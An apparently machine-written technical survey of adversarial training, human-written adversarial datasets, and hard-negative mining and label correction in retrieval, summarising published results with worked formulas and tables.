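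Adversarial training with too few examples can lower accuracy under the attack it trains against. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) proved this for a linear classifier in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*. Their proof covers what they call directed attacks, which remove information about the class, such as darkening a bird or covering part of a road sign.

In their model, a distance r separates two classes along one signal direction, and every other direction holds random noise. When there are fewer training examples than noise directions, the noise alone can also separate the training examples perfectly, by some margin γ. The classifier that stays as far as possible from every example then uses signal and noise in the ratio

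$$(r - 2\varepsilon) : 2\gamma$$

where ε is the size of the attack in training. Suppose r is 12 and γ is 6. Ordinary training gives signal and noise equal weight, 12 to 12. Training against attacks of size 4.5 brings the classes closer together along the signal direction and changes the ratio to 3 to 12. The classifier is now harder to sway through the signal, but only because it hardly uses the signal, and it makes more mistakes on new examples before anybody attacks them. In this setting, Clarysse and colleagues prove that error under attack always rises with ε.

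They found the same pattern in neural networks telling water birds from land birds while an attacker changed the lighting on the bird. With 20 training pictures, adversarial training made the network slightly less sensitive to the lighting but much worse at recognising birds. Adversarial training helped when there were many more pictures. This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 scores, because those come from faint changes and millions of pictures, while these attacks make visible changes aimed at the object.

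### Why a perfect attack can still favour a shortcut

The problems so far have come from a weak generator or too little data. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) describes a problem that has neither cause. The paper studies linear regression, where a model predicts a number Y from features X as the weighted sum ⟨X, θ⟩. Some features are *core* and determine Y, apart from a little noise. Others are *spurious* and correlate with the core features but don't influence Y themselves. The attacker may add to X any change δ whose size, measured in the Lp norm, is at most ε.

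The change shifts the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩. The largest shift the attacker can achieve is ε‖θ‖_q, where the Lq norm is the *dual* of the Lp norm, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker will always push in the direction of the existing error, so the worst squared error is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

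Moayeri and colleagues assume that the features and the noise are Gaussian. If σ_θ² is the model's ordinary mean squared error, the average size of its error is then √(2/π) σ_θ, and the expected loss becomes

$$\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,\sigma_\theta\|\theta\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

The formula no longer includes the attacker, only ordinary error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. For an L2 attack the penalty is on their L2 norm, which is its own dual, and for an L-infinity attack it is on their L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values.

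Suppose a bird's shape is a core feature, the amount of water behind it is a spurious one, and the two almost always have the same value. A model could put a weight of 1 on shape, or 0.5 on each feature, and make nearly the same predictions. The L2 norm of the weights is 1 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. Training against an L2 attack therefore favors using the background, even if predictions get slightly worse, because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between two features.

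The L1 norm is 1 in both cases, so an L-infinity attack gives no such reward, because its limit applies to each feature separately and the attacker can change both by the full amount. This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If the water feature's values are three times as large, a weight of 0.33 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on shape. The L1 norm falls to 0.33, and the model does best under a strong enough attack by relying on the background, where a change of size ε makes less difference.

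Moayeri and colleagues' simulations, with two core and three spurious features, gave the same results. When they weakened the correlation between the core and spurious features, performance fell more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones. A stronger generator couldn't have prevented this, because the formula already uses the exact worst change. The shortcut was in the original data, and the objective increased the benefit of using it.

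### Twenty networks on five datasets

Real images don't divide so neatly into core and spurious features, so Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They used two architectures and trained each against L2 or L-infinity attacks, with five strengths per attack type. They then compared these networks with ordinary ones of the same architectures.

ImageNet-9 tests how much accuracy falls when an object is pasted onto a background from a random class instead of its own. Nine of the ten networks trained against L2 attacks lost more accuracy than the ordinary network, but only five of the ten trained against L-infinity attacks did. One of the L2 networks lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart. In Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, 95% of the training pictures have the matching background. All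 ten L2 networks and six of the L-infinity networks had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary networks.

Two more datasets, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, mark which part of a picture matters, so Moayeri and colleagues could compare the effects of adding noise there and elsewhere. L2 training made networks less sensitive to the important part relative to the rest on both datasets. L-infinity training did so only on RIVAL10, which has 10 classes instead of 1,000. They suggest that backgrounds differ more between a few broad classes, which would make backgrounds a larger-scale feature in the theory's sense, but they didn't measure this.

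Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on the fifth dataset, ObjectNet, than their lower clean accuracy would predict. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and places. On ImageNet-C, where blur and noise damage the whole picture but leave the object in its usual setting, accuracy fell only in proportion to the loss of clean accuracy. The ObjectNet result helps to rule out the possibility that these networks simply do worse on everything. The evidence is good for L2 training and mixed for L-infinity training, the kind used to set the CIFAR-10 records.

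In a last experiment, the team took the opposite approach. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures, most of them red in five of the classes and green in the other five, and trained networks on them. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the networks did on attacked test pictures with the same tints. The improvement under attack was up to four times the improvement on clean pictures. A shortcut can therefore account for part of a good score under attack, if it is hard to disturb and the test data preserve it.

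## Do examples that people write to fool a model make better training data?

An attack algorithm can search only the changes its designers allowed, but a person trying to fool a model can use an idiom, some arithmetic or a fact from outside the text. Researchers hope that a model trained on these human-written examples will have to learn the task, because shortcuts learned from one dataset no longer work.

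Researchers usually follow the procedure from *Adversarial NLI*, in which workers see the model's answer to each example they write and earn a bonus for fooling it. Other people check the labels. *Dynabench* initially used this procedure for inference (deciding whether a passage implies a statement), question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

Early results were encouraging. Nie and colleagues replaced part of the ordinary training data for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, with an equal number of Adversarial NLI examples. Accuracy on held-out adversarial examples rose from 48.0% to 73.3% for the first round of writing and from 31.1% to 40.5% for the third, and accuracy on ordinary tests didn't fall. But the held-out examples were produced in the same way as the adversarial training examples. The adversarial data also had longer passages than some of the ordinary data,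 so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of trying to fool a model.

### A randomised comparison

To isolate the effect of trying to fool a model, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT and another tried to fool ELECTRA, two language models similar to RoBERTa. The third wrote questions with no model involved. All three groups used the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. Workers wrote five questions about each passage they saw and highlighted the answers in the text.

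Every worker earned $0.75 per five questions. Those in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, which could double their pay. Other workers checked about 20% of the questions, and the team discarded all work from anyone who made too many errors. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

The team then matched the training sets by the number of questions about each passage. If three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, one training set received those three. A second received three chosen at random from the same five. A third received three random questions that the group with no model had written about that passage. Each set had about 11,300 questions. The team built three more sets in the same way for ELECTRA, then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set.

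They first tested the models on questions that people in an earlier project had written to fool other models. They scored the models by exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the recorded one. Training on questions that had fooled BERT, instead of ordinary questions, raised RoBERTa's score from 12.8 to 21.9 on questions aimed at RoBERTa and from 40.0 to 46.3 on questions aimed at the older model BiDAF. BERT's score rose by less than 2 points on the questions aimed at RoBERTa and fell by 5 on those aimed at BiDAF.

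The results were worse on twelve question-answering datasets from other sources. BERT did significantly better with ordinary training questions on nine of them, by more than 10 points on six. On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, it scored 35.1 with ordinary questions and 23.5 with questions that had fooled it. RoBERTa and ELECTRA also did better with ordinary questions on every dataset except DROP, whose question writers had also been required to write questions that a model got wrong. So training on adversarial questions mainly prepared models for other adversarial questions.

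### Successful attacks taught less than random attempts

The randomly chosen attempts make it possible to separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the successes. These are the average exact-match scores over the twelve outside datasets:

| Training questions | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.2 | 43.9 | 35.9 |
| Random attempts to fool BERT | 30.2 | 42.6 | 34.5 |
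| Only the attempts that fooled BERT | 23.4 | 38.0 | 29.5 |

Each of the three models did better on all twelve datasets when trained on the random attempts than when trained on the successful ones. Trying to fool BERT made the questions slightly worse as training data, but most of the harm came from discarding the questions BERT could answer.

Part of the explanation is that the datasets contained different mixes of questions. Each training set came with a held-out set of 1,130 questions made in the same way. The number beginning with "when" fell from 148 in the ordinary set to 103 among random attempts and 50 among successful ones. Questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 182 to 159, while "what" questions rose from 416 to 492 to 587. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates and names, so workers who noticed this stopped asking about them. Keeping only the successful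 attempts then removed many of the date questions that remained. A model trained on those attempts was therefore trained on about a third as many "when" questions as it would have been with ordinary data.

Workers also looked for tricks. Despite instructions not to ask about the form of the passage, one worker asked for the number that is one less than the largest number in the text. In samples of 100 questions from each set, 18 of the randomly chosen attempts to fool BERT needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary questions. Attempts to fool ELECTRA showed no such increase, so the bias toward numerical questions depended on which model the workers faced.

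Label errors are another likely cause, because adversarial collection tends to select for them and most questions went unchecked. The study can't show how much of the gap comes from bad labels and how much from missing question types.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected questions written to fool fixed models. In practice, a developer would retrain the model and send the workers back to find new errors. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, did this for twenty rounds on an inference task with the labels entailed and not entailed. To make this many rounds feasible, they used only ten passages, taken from old books on subjects such as yellow fever and the physics of sound.

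The team compared three ways of collecting statements. Some workers wrote with no model, some wrote against a fixed RoBERTa, and some wrote against a RoBERTa that the team retrained after every round on everything collected so far. Each method produced 11,000 statements over 20 rounds of 550. At least three other workers independently labelled each statement, and the team kept the statements on which these workers strongly agreed, which left between 6,911 and 7,684 per method.

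Researchers wrote about 1,000 test statements on the same ten passages, covering many kinds of inference, without a model to fool. Training on ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds, after which those results levelled off. After twenty rounds, the model trained on statements written against the updated RoBERTa made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. It scored 84.4%, which implies a score of about 79% for the other. The model trained on statements written against the fixed RoBERTa scored between those two. People averaged 93.2%.

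The statements written against the updated model were also longer, used a wider vocabulary and resembled each other less than ordinary ones. They contained fewer shortcuts too. A model shown only the statement, without the passage, could guess the answer 75.4% of the time in the ordinary data but 69.7% in the data written against the updated model. Ordinary data has shortcuts too because people paid to write thousands of sentences fall into habits, and having to fool a model discourages the habits it has already learned.

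Each adversarial example costs about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial examples better value for a large dataset, because adding more ordinary examples eventually stopped helping.

The result covers one task and ten passages, and the test used the same passages as the training data. The team also ran two outside tests: MNLI, a large general inference dataset, and HANS, which exposes models that rely on overlapping words. Models trained with the three methods had similar scores on these tests, no better than the model they had all started from.

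### What reconciles the two studies?

The studies don't conflict much on outside data. Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial data lowered performance there, and Wallace and colleagues found no improvement. The advantage after twenty rounds was on new statements about familiar passages, which is much easier than generalising to biomedical questions.

Coverage probably explains much of the remaining difference. Kaushik and colleagues' training set of questions that had fooled BERT had about three questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues ended up with nearly 700 statements per passage. Varied, hard examples are difficult to learn from when there are only a few of each kind. Ordinary examples repeat the common cases, which helps at first but later becomes redundant. In Wallace and colleagues' study, ordinary data worked better until workers had written about 220 statements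 per passage, far more than the question-answering study had.

Wallace and colleagues should also have benefited from training on every statement that passed the label check, whether or not it had fooled the model. Their data was therefore more like Kaushik and colleagues' random attempts than the successful ones, and the random attempts did only a little worse than ordinary questions.

Updating the model had a smaller effect. Wallace and colleagues also used their data to train ALBERT, a different language model. It scored 83.1% after training on ordinary data, 84.6% after training on data written to fool the fixed RoBERTa, and 85.8% after training on data written to fool the updated one. More than half of the 2.7-point gain came without any updating.

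More rounds don't guarantee progress. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied an idealised process in which people find all of a classifier's errors and add them to the training data for the next one. Each classifier may get a fraction ε of its own training mix wrong. If the starting data is close enough to the real task, a majority vote of the first three classifiers has an error of order ε², because the vote fails only where at least two of them are wrong. If ε is 10%, the error is 1%, up to a constant factor.

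Shirali and colleagues show that after three rounds the error may never fall below that order, because the classifier can forget what it learned from earlier batches. If the mix has grown to ten equal batches and ε is still 10%, a classifier could get one whole batch of old errors wrong and still meet its target. This is a worst-case result. Wallace and colleagues' models kept improving well past the third round, although their progress was levelling off by the twentieth. The theory also implies that where some labels are wrong, the process increasingly concentrates on the mislabelled examples, since a good classifier's correct answers to them keep being counted as errors.

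*Mixing in ordinary data* reduces the harm but doesn't always remove it. Wallace and colleagues used models already trained on large ordinary inference datasets. When Kaushik and colleagues added their adversarial questions to 23,100 existing ones, BERT fully regained its performance on held-out questions from the existing set. On the twelve outside datasets, however, the average score was still 6.1 points lower after adding successful attacks than after adding ordinary questions. Without mixing, the gap was 9.8 points. For random attempts, mixing shrank the gap from 3.0 to 1.8 points. Mixing seems to protect performance mainly on the kind of data used in the mix.

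No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Of the five, keeping the failed attempts has the most direct evidence, because the random attempts and the successful ones came from the same workers and passages.

### The model in the loop shapes the data

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, collected three sets of 10,000 training questions. Each question had to fool BiDAF in the first set, BERT in the second and RoBERTa in the third, in order of increasing strength. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores after training on each set, or on 10,000 ordinary questions from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset:

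| Training questions | SQuAD test | Questions that fooled BiDAF | Questions that fooled BERT | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Using a stronger model did not produce better training data. Training on questions that had fooled the weakest model, BiDAF, helped almost as much on the hardest test as training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa. It helped more on the other two adversarial tests and did much less harm to performance on ordinary questions. With image attacks, training against a stronger attack helped because its perturbations were harder to predict. When people write the questions, a stronger model leads them further from what people normally ask. The questions also become harder for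 people to answer. When other people attempted the held-out questions, about 12% of those written to fool BiDAF and 17% of those written to fool RoBERTa failed the check.

When Bartolo and colleagues added the full SQuAD training set of about 88,000 questions, scores on ordinary questions no longer dropped. RoBERTa scored 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone and between 86.5 and 86.7 with any of the adversarial sets added. The test questions also came from SQuAD, so the result fits the pattern that mixed training preserves performance on the kinds of data included in the mix.

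The type of question again depended on which model people were trying to fool. Comparisons, such as asking which of two things is larger, made up 11% of a sample of questions aimed at BiDAF, but 1% of those aimed at BERT and 3% of those aimed at RoBERTa. Some questions exploited only the quirks of one trained copy of a model. BERT retrained on the same data with a different random starting point correctly answered 19.7% of a held-out set of questions that the original had got entirely wrong.

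The effect also depends on the model being trained. BiDAF learned almost nothing from questions that had fooled it and lost more than 30 points on SQuAD. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, BERT lost more on outside datasets than RoBERTa or ELECTRA did. More capable models may learn more from difficult questions, so the size of these losses may not carry over to the far larger models of 2026.

Around a third of the examples in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI involved numbers or quantities. Adding the whole dataset to RoBERTa's training data raised its score on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but barely changed its scores on tests involving negation and misleading word overlap. The model seems to have learned something real, but only about the kinds of errors that the writers chose to exploit.

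The wording of the adversarial statements also contains regular cues to the right answer. On rounds two and three, the full RoBERTa scored 48.9% and 44.4%, while a version that saw only the written statement, never the passage, scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Guessing would give 33%. Nie and colleagues attribute the small gap to the difficulty of the test, and a model trained on their data alone did reach about 86% on MNLI. But a statement-only model trained on ordinary data scored no better than chance on those rounds, so the first one must have learned the cues from the adversarial data. The cues aren't just the habits of individual writers, because scores on work by people absent from the training data were only about 4 points lower than on the whole test.

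Researchers have tried to make the data less dependent on one target model or one writing style. For its fourth round of inference data, *Dynabench* used two target models with different architectures. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers existing questions to edit. *DynaSent* (2020), a sentiment dataset, had workers edit sentences from restaurant and business reviews, and found that the edited sentences were more natural and varied than those written from scratch. That comparison did not measure how well models learned from the sentences.

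### Can a program imitate human attackers?

Attacks written by people are expensive to collect. To get more of them, in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a text generator on the first round of Adversarial NLI and had it write attacks in the same style. They used the generated attacks to train BERT, then tested it on the second and third rounds, which the generator had not seen.

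One version of the generator took a passage and a label and imitated the human statements. Another also used a small classifier to steer each word towards the intended label. For comparison, the team used TextFooler, a program that replaces the words a model relies on most while trying to keep the meaning.

| Added to the first-round human attacks | Accuracy, round 2 | Accuracy, round 3 | Correct labels | Attack success |
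|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.5% | 29.4% | – | – |
| TextFooler | 27.9% | 30.3% | 51% | 98% |
| Direct imitation | 39.1% | 40.2% | 39% | 87% |
| Steered imitation | 43.4% | 39.9% | 78% | 88% |

TextFooler had the highest attack success rate, measured as the share of correctly labelled attacks that fooled a BERT already trained on the first round, but its examples were the least useful for training. They were also statistically closer to the second round than the examples from direct imitation were, so similarity to future attacks didn't predict usefulness either. Kaushik and colleagues also found that an example's success against a model is a poor guide to its value as training data, but this comparison covers too few generators to establish a general rule.

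It is less clear what BERT learned from the imitations. With three possible labels, 39% correct is little better than guessing, yet direct imitation raised accuracy by 7 to 11 points. The resulting scores were no higher than those of Nie and colleagues' statement-only RoBERTa on the same rounds. Some of the gain may therefore have come from amplifying the writers' phrasing, though the comparison is loose because that RoBERTa had trained on all three rounds. Training on the imitations also lowered accuracy on ordinary inference tests.

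Sinha and colleagues ran a second experiment on hate speech, where steered imitation raised the score by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 in each of two later rounds, about the size of the measurement error. In both experiments, the later rounds were fixed datasets rather than new attacks on the newly trained models. People attacking those models might have quickly found other weaknesses.

By 2026, human writers were one of several sources of attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) lists people, prompted language models and real attacks on deployed systems as existing sources, and argues for using trained attackers to get both scale and variety. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) used both model-written attacks, which covered more topics, and human-written ones, which he found more nuanced.

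People are also useful for testing a finished model, since they can adapt to it. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training language models to follow the right instructions when instructions conflict, offered 127 people a bounty for breaking GPT-5-Mini before and after training. Their success rate fell from 36.2% to 11.7% of tasks, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained version and 33 against the original. The tasks came from the dataset itself, so the result shows resistance to new attackers but not to new kinds of task.

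### Disturbing a robot's teacher

In robotics, a person can make training examples harder without trying to fool a model. Robots often learn from recordings of people operating them remotely. In *Adversarial Data Collection*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) added a second person who interfered during the recording. As the operator guided the arm towards an orange, the second person might move or turn the orange, shift the plate it was meant for, or change the instruction to name a different plate. The operator had to adjust, and the recording included the correction.

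The team compared 80 disturbed recordings with 120 ordinary ones, which contained about the same number of video frames. They trained one copy of a pretrained robot model on each set to pick up fruit and put it on a plate. When the fruit was near the middle of a table of normal height, both models usually succeeded. When it was elsewhere on the table, the model trained on disturbed recordings succeeded every time, while the one trained on ordinary recordings always failed. A model trained on only a fifth of the disturbed recordings had an average success rate of 65% across static and changing scenes, compared with 24% for the model trained on all the ordinary recordings.

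Those figures probably overstate the value of the disturbances. Ordinary recordings kept the fruit near the centre of the table, and only the disturbed set varied the table's height. Huang and colleagues didn't make any recordings with varied positions and heights but no interference, which would have allowed a fairer comparison. Moving the fruit between recordings might have produced much of the gain. The tests with moving objects and changing instructions repeated the disturbances used in training, and each task had only ten trials.

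Some results are harder to explain as practice for the test. When Huang and colleagues blanked out one of the robot's cameras, which they hadn't done during recording, the robot trained on undisturbed recordings never succeeded, while the one trained on disturbed recordings succeeded 55% of the time. The latter also tried again after closing its gripper on nothing. The operators had sometimes missed when the second person moved the fruit, and the recordings included both the miss and the second attempt.

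## When are the hardest examples the wrong ones to learn from?

Human-written attacks are expensive partly because other people have to check the labels. Hard-example mining avoids this cost by repeatedly selecting the examples in existing data on which the current model has the highest loss. Usually nobody looks at these examples, so the method depends on the labels being right where the model disagrees with them most.

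### From objects to faces

This is a fairly safe assumption in object detection. A detector scans thousands of patches per picture, and *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) explains that far more of them show easy background than objects. If annotators have marked every object, the background patches that mining selects really are background.

Face recognition is less forgiving. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn each photograph into a point, with photographs of the same person close together. It learned from triplets consisting of an anchor photograph, a *positive* showing the same person, and a *negative* showing somebody else. If the squared distances from the anchor are d₊ to the positive and d₋ to the negative, the loss is

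$$\max(0,\; d_+ - d_- + \alpha)$$

where the margin α was 0.2. The loss is zero once the negative is further away than the positive by at least the margin.

Schroff and colleagues had over 100 million training photographs and expected mislabelled and badly taken ones to dominate the hardest examples. If one person's photographs are labelled with two different names, for instance, a pair with different names looks like an extremely hard negative. The researchers therefore searched for hard negatives only within each training batch, usually of about 1,800 photographs.

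Even then, the hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training, giving every face the same point. This may be because collapsing lowers the loss for a network that sees only triplets in which the negative is closer than the positive. The formula gives those triplets a loss above 0.2, but exactly 0.2 if all faces share one point. Schroff and colleagues instead chose *semi-hard* negatives, which are further away than the positive but still within the margin. If d₊ is 0.5, these are the negatives between 0.5 and 0.7.

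Later work showed that the hardest examples can be useful. An experiment in *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) used batches of only 72 pictures, and the hardest negatives gave the best results with no collapse. The hardest of 72 is usually much less extreme than the hardest of 1,800, which may explain the difference. In *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (2020), Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues changed the loss function so that training on the hardest negatives worked, and set records on datasets where members of a class look very different. So collapse is at least partly an optimisation problem. Better optimisation doesn't help with wrong labels, because it makes the model fit them more closely.

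### One labelled passage in a million

Wrong labels matter most in document retrieval. A retriever turns a question and every passage in a collection into vectors, then returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. In training, a positive is a passage labelled as relevant to the question, and a negative is any passage treated as irrelevant. A *hard negative* is a negative that a search model ranks highly. A *false negative* is a relevant passage used as a negative because nobody labelled it.

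False negatives are common because nobody can read a whole collection for every question. MS MARCO, a standard training set built from searches on Bing, has 8.8 million passages but an average of 1.1 labelled positives per question. Its annotators saw only a few passages retrieved by an existing search system and picked the relevant ones, as Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*.

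Suppose six passages in a collection of a million answer a certain question, but only one of them is labelled "relevant". A negative drawn at random from the unlabelled passages is wrong, meaning it answers the question, about 0.0005% of the time. Suppose the retriever's top 20 results include the labelled passage and four of the five unlabelled answers. Mining removes the labelled passage and uses the remaining 19 as negatives, of which 4, or 21%, are wrong. A better retriever might find all five, which would make the mined data worse.

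The usual training objective is the contrastive loss

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where s₊ is the question's similarity to the positive, s₁ to s_m are its similarities to the m negatives, and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Its derivative with respect to one negative's similarity is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{m}e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

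Training therefore pushes down hardest on the negatives with the highest scores. Suppose τ is 1 and the four false negatives score 2 points higher than the fifteen real negatives. Each false negative then receives about 7.4 times (e²) as much downward pressure as a real one. Together, the four make up 21% of the negatives but receive 66% of the pressure.

A retriever trained to separate one labelled passage from four others that are just as relevant can't use relevance to tell them apart. It has to use something else, such as length or phrasing, or memorise the labelled passage. Training may also lower the score of the labelled passage, because it resembles the other four.

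A retriever trained on false negatives can learn the wrong thing without taking a shortcut, because those examples are mislabeled. In the reading-comprehension and image experiments, by contrast, the labels were correct, but the models learned to predict them from generator artifacts, which was easier than doing the task. Varying how the miner works won't necessarily fix the false negatives if every version uses the same labels, and a test with the same gaps in its labels can count the resulting mistakes as correct.

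### How much harm do false negatives do?

Harder negatives help up to a point. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) compares published results on MS MARCO. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, shown here multiplied by 100. Training with other questions' positives as negatives gave 26.1. Adding hard negatives found by BM25, a word-matching search method, gave 29.9. ANCE, which repeatedly mines new negatives with the retriever being trained, reached 33.0.

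In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) trained a retriever that scored 33.3 when its negatives were the positives for other questions in a very large batch. Adding hard negatives from the top of the retriever's own results lowered the score to 26.0. They read the top unlabelled passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were relevant or highly relevant. For a question asking the name of the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon, the top "negative" gave the correct answer, the Thompson test.

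Qu and colleagues next filtered the negatives with a *cross-encoder*, a model that reads the question and passage together. It judges relevance more accurately than a retriever but is too slow to run on a whole collection for each search. They kept only the passages it scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the retriever's score rose to 36.4. The hard negatives were useful once most of the false negatives were removed. They trained the cross-encoder on negatives drawn at random from the top 1,000 results, where false negatives should be much rarer than in the first few.

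*Condenser* (2021) reports a conflicting result. Its retriever, which had better pretraining, improved when it trained on unfiltered hard negatives that it had mined itself. The paper suggests that a better retriever finds better negatives. This is somewhat puzzling, since a better retriever should also find more unlabelled relevant passages. Still, the result shows that unfiltered mining isn't always harmful.

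### Similarity ceilings

The easiest remedy is to skip the top-ranked passages. *Piccolo2* (2024), a text-embedding model, took its negatives from ranks 50 to 100 because higher-ranked ones usually lowered performance, partly due to inaccurate labels. But a fixed range discards real hard negatives when a question has only one relevant passage, and it can still include relevant passages as negatives when a question has a hundred of them.

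*NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) instead compared each candidate's similarity score with the positive's. The best rule it tested accepted only negatives scoring below 95% of the positive's score. For a question whose positive scores 0.80, the ceiling is 0.76, and for one whose positive scores 0.50, it is 0.475. An absolute ceiling of 0.70 would accept passages for the second question that score well above its positive.

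With this ceiling in place, Moreira and colleagues found that larger and more accurate mining models supplied more useful negatives. BM25's negatives were the least useful, worse than random ones, although earlier work had found them helpful.

The ceiling is now common practice. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (Takehi, Clavié and colleagues, 2025) used it for two small search models. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (Moreira, Ak and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model that searches images of document pages. That model ranked first on the ViDoRe V3 leaderboard in February 2026. *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026), a multilingual dataset of questions and answers, includes a relevance score for every mined negative so that users can set their own threshold.

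A ceiling can also remove the examples that mining was meant to find. When the mining model wrongly ranks an irrelevant passage above the positive, that passage would be a useful training example, but it always scores above the ceiling. The semi-hard rule for faces has the same drawback. Neither rule can distinguish model errors from labeling errors, so both discard the examples where the model and the labels disagree most.

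### Relabelling with language models

Telling the two kinds of mistake apart requires reading the passage. Thakur and colleagues used language models for this, working with a collection of 15 retrieval datasets that many developers use for training. Before correcting any labels, they dropped eight of the datasets, which cut the training set from 1.6 million question–passage pairs to 680,000. This raised the average nDCG@10 on BEIR, a set of retrieval benchmarks, from 51.9 to 52.9. nDCG@10 scores the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant passages nearer the top.

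That 1.0-point gain shows that more data isn't always better, but not that false negatives were the cause, since the datasets differ in many other ways. Thakur and colleagues also used BEIR results to decide which datasets to keep, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

They then used GPT-4o mini, a cheap language model, to flag possible false negatives in the seven remaining datasets, and the more accurate GPT-4o to recheck them. GPT-4o confirmed at least one false negative for 326,301 of the 485,823 MS MARCO training pairs, or 67%, although the paper's text gives 56%. In SciDocsRR, a dataset of scientific papers, the share was about 3%.

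The team compared three ways of handling these passages, using a small retriever, E5, and a much larger one based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They tested both on BEIR and on AIR-Bench, which covers specialised fields such as law and finance.

| False negatives | E5, BEIR | Qwen, BEIR | E5, AIR-Bench | Qwen, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 50.8 | 50.4 | 36.8 | 34.8 |
| Whole training example dropped | 50.6 | – | 36.4 | – |
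| Removed from the negatives | 51.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 | 34.8 |
| Relabelled as positives | 51.5 | 51.8 | 38.6 | 36.5 |

Relabelling the false negatives as positives raised scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points on BEIR and by 1.7 to 1.8 on AIR-Bench. Removing them instead helped much less, and did not help the Qwen retriever. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the extra positives rather than from no longer training on wrong labels.

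This effect is much smaller than the 10-point difference that filtering made for Qu and colleagues, probably because the data contained fewer errors. MS MARCO examples in this collection averaged 25 hard negatives each, and across the seven datasets, 58% of the affected examples contained just one false negative. In Qu and colleagues' sample, most of the top-ranked negatives were false negatives.

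The AIR-Bench gains call for some caution because language models also generated that benchmark, and they may judge relevance much as GPT-4o does. The new labels aren't always right. For 670 pairs of questions and hard negatives, GPT-4o's agreement with human judges was 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o mini scored 0.32. One training question asked whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* was a food magazine, and GPT-4o accepted passages about other food magazines as relevant. In another case, the original positive was wrong. The question was when the top professional ice hockey league began, and the positive gave 1997, the year a single team was founded, while a passage labeled negative gave the correct year, 1917.

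In *ARHN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-4o with open-weight models. The language model copies out any part of each passage that answers the question, then ranks these extracts. The method relabels passages that rank above the original positive as positives, removes lower-ranked passages that still contain an answer, and keeps only passages with no answer as negatives.

With a 32-billion-parameter model as the judge, E5's BEIR score rose from 50.8 to 52.1. A 95% ceiling on the same data gave 51.1. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the score fell to 50.1, so correction by a weak judge can be worse than no correction. The smaller judge changed or removed an average of 7.0 out of every ten negatives, compared with 3.8 for the larger one, and agreed with people less often.

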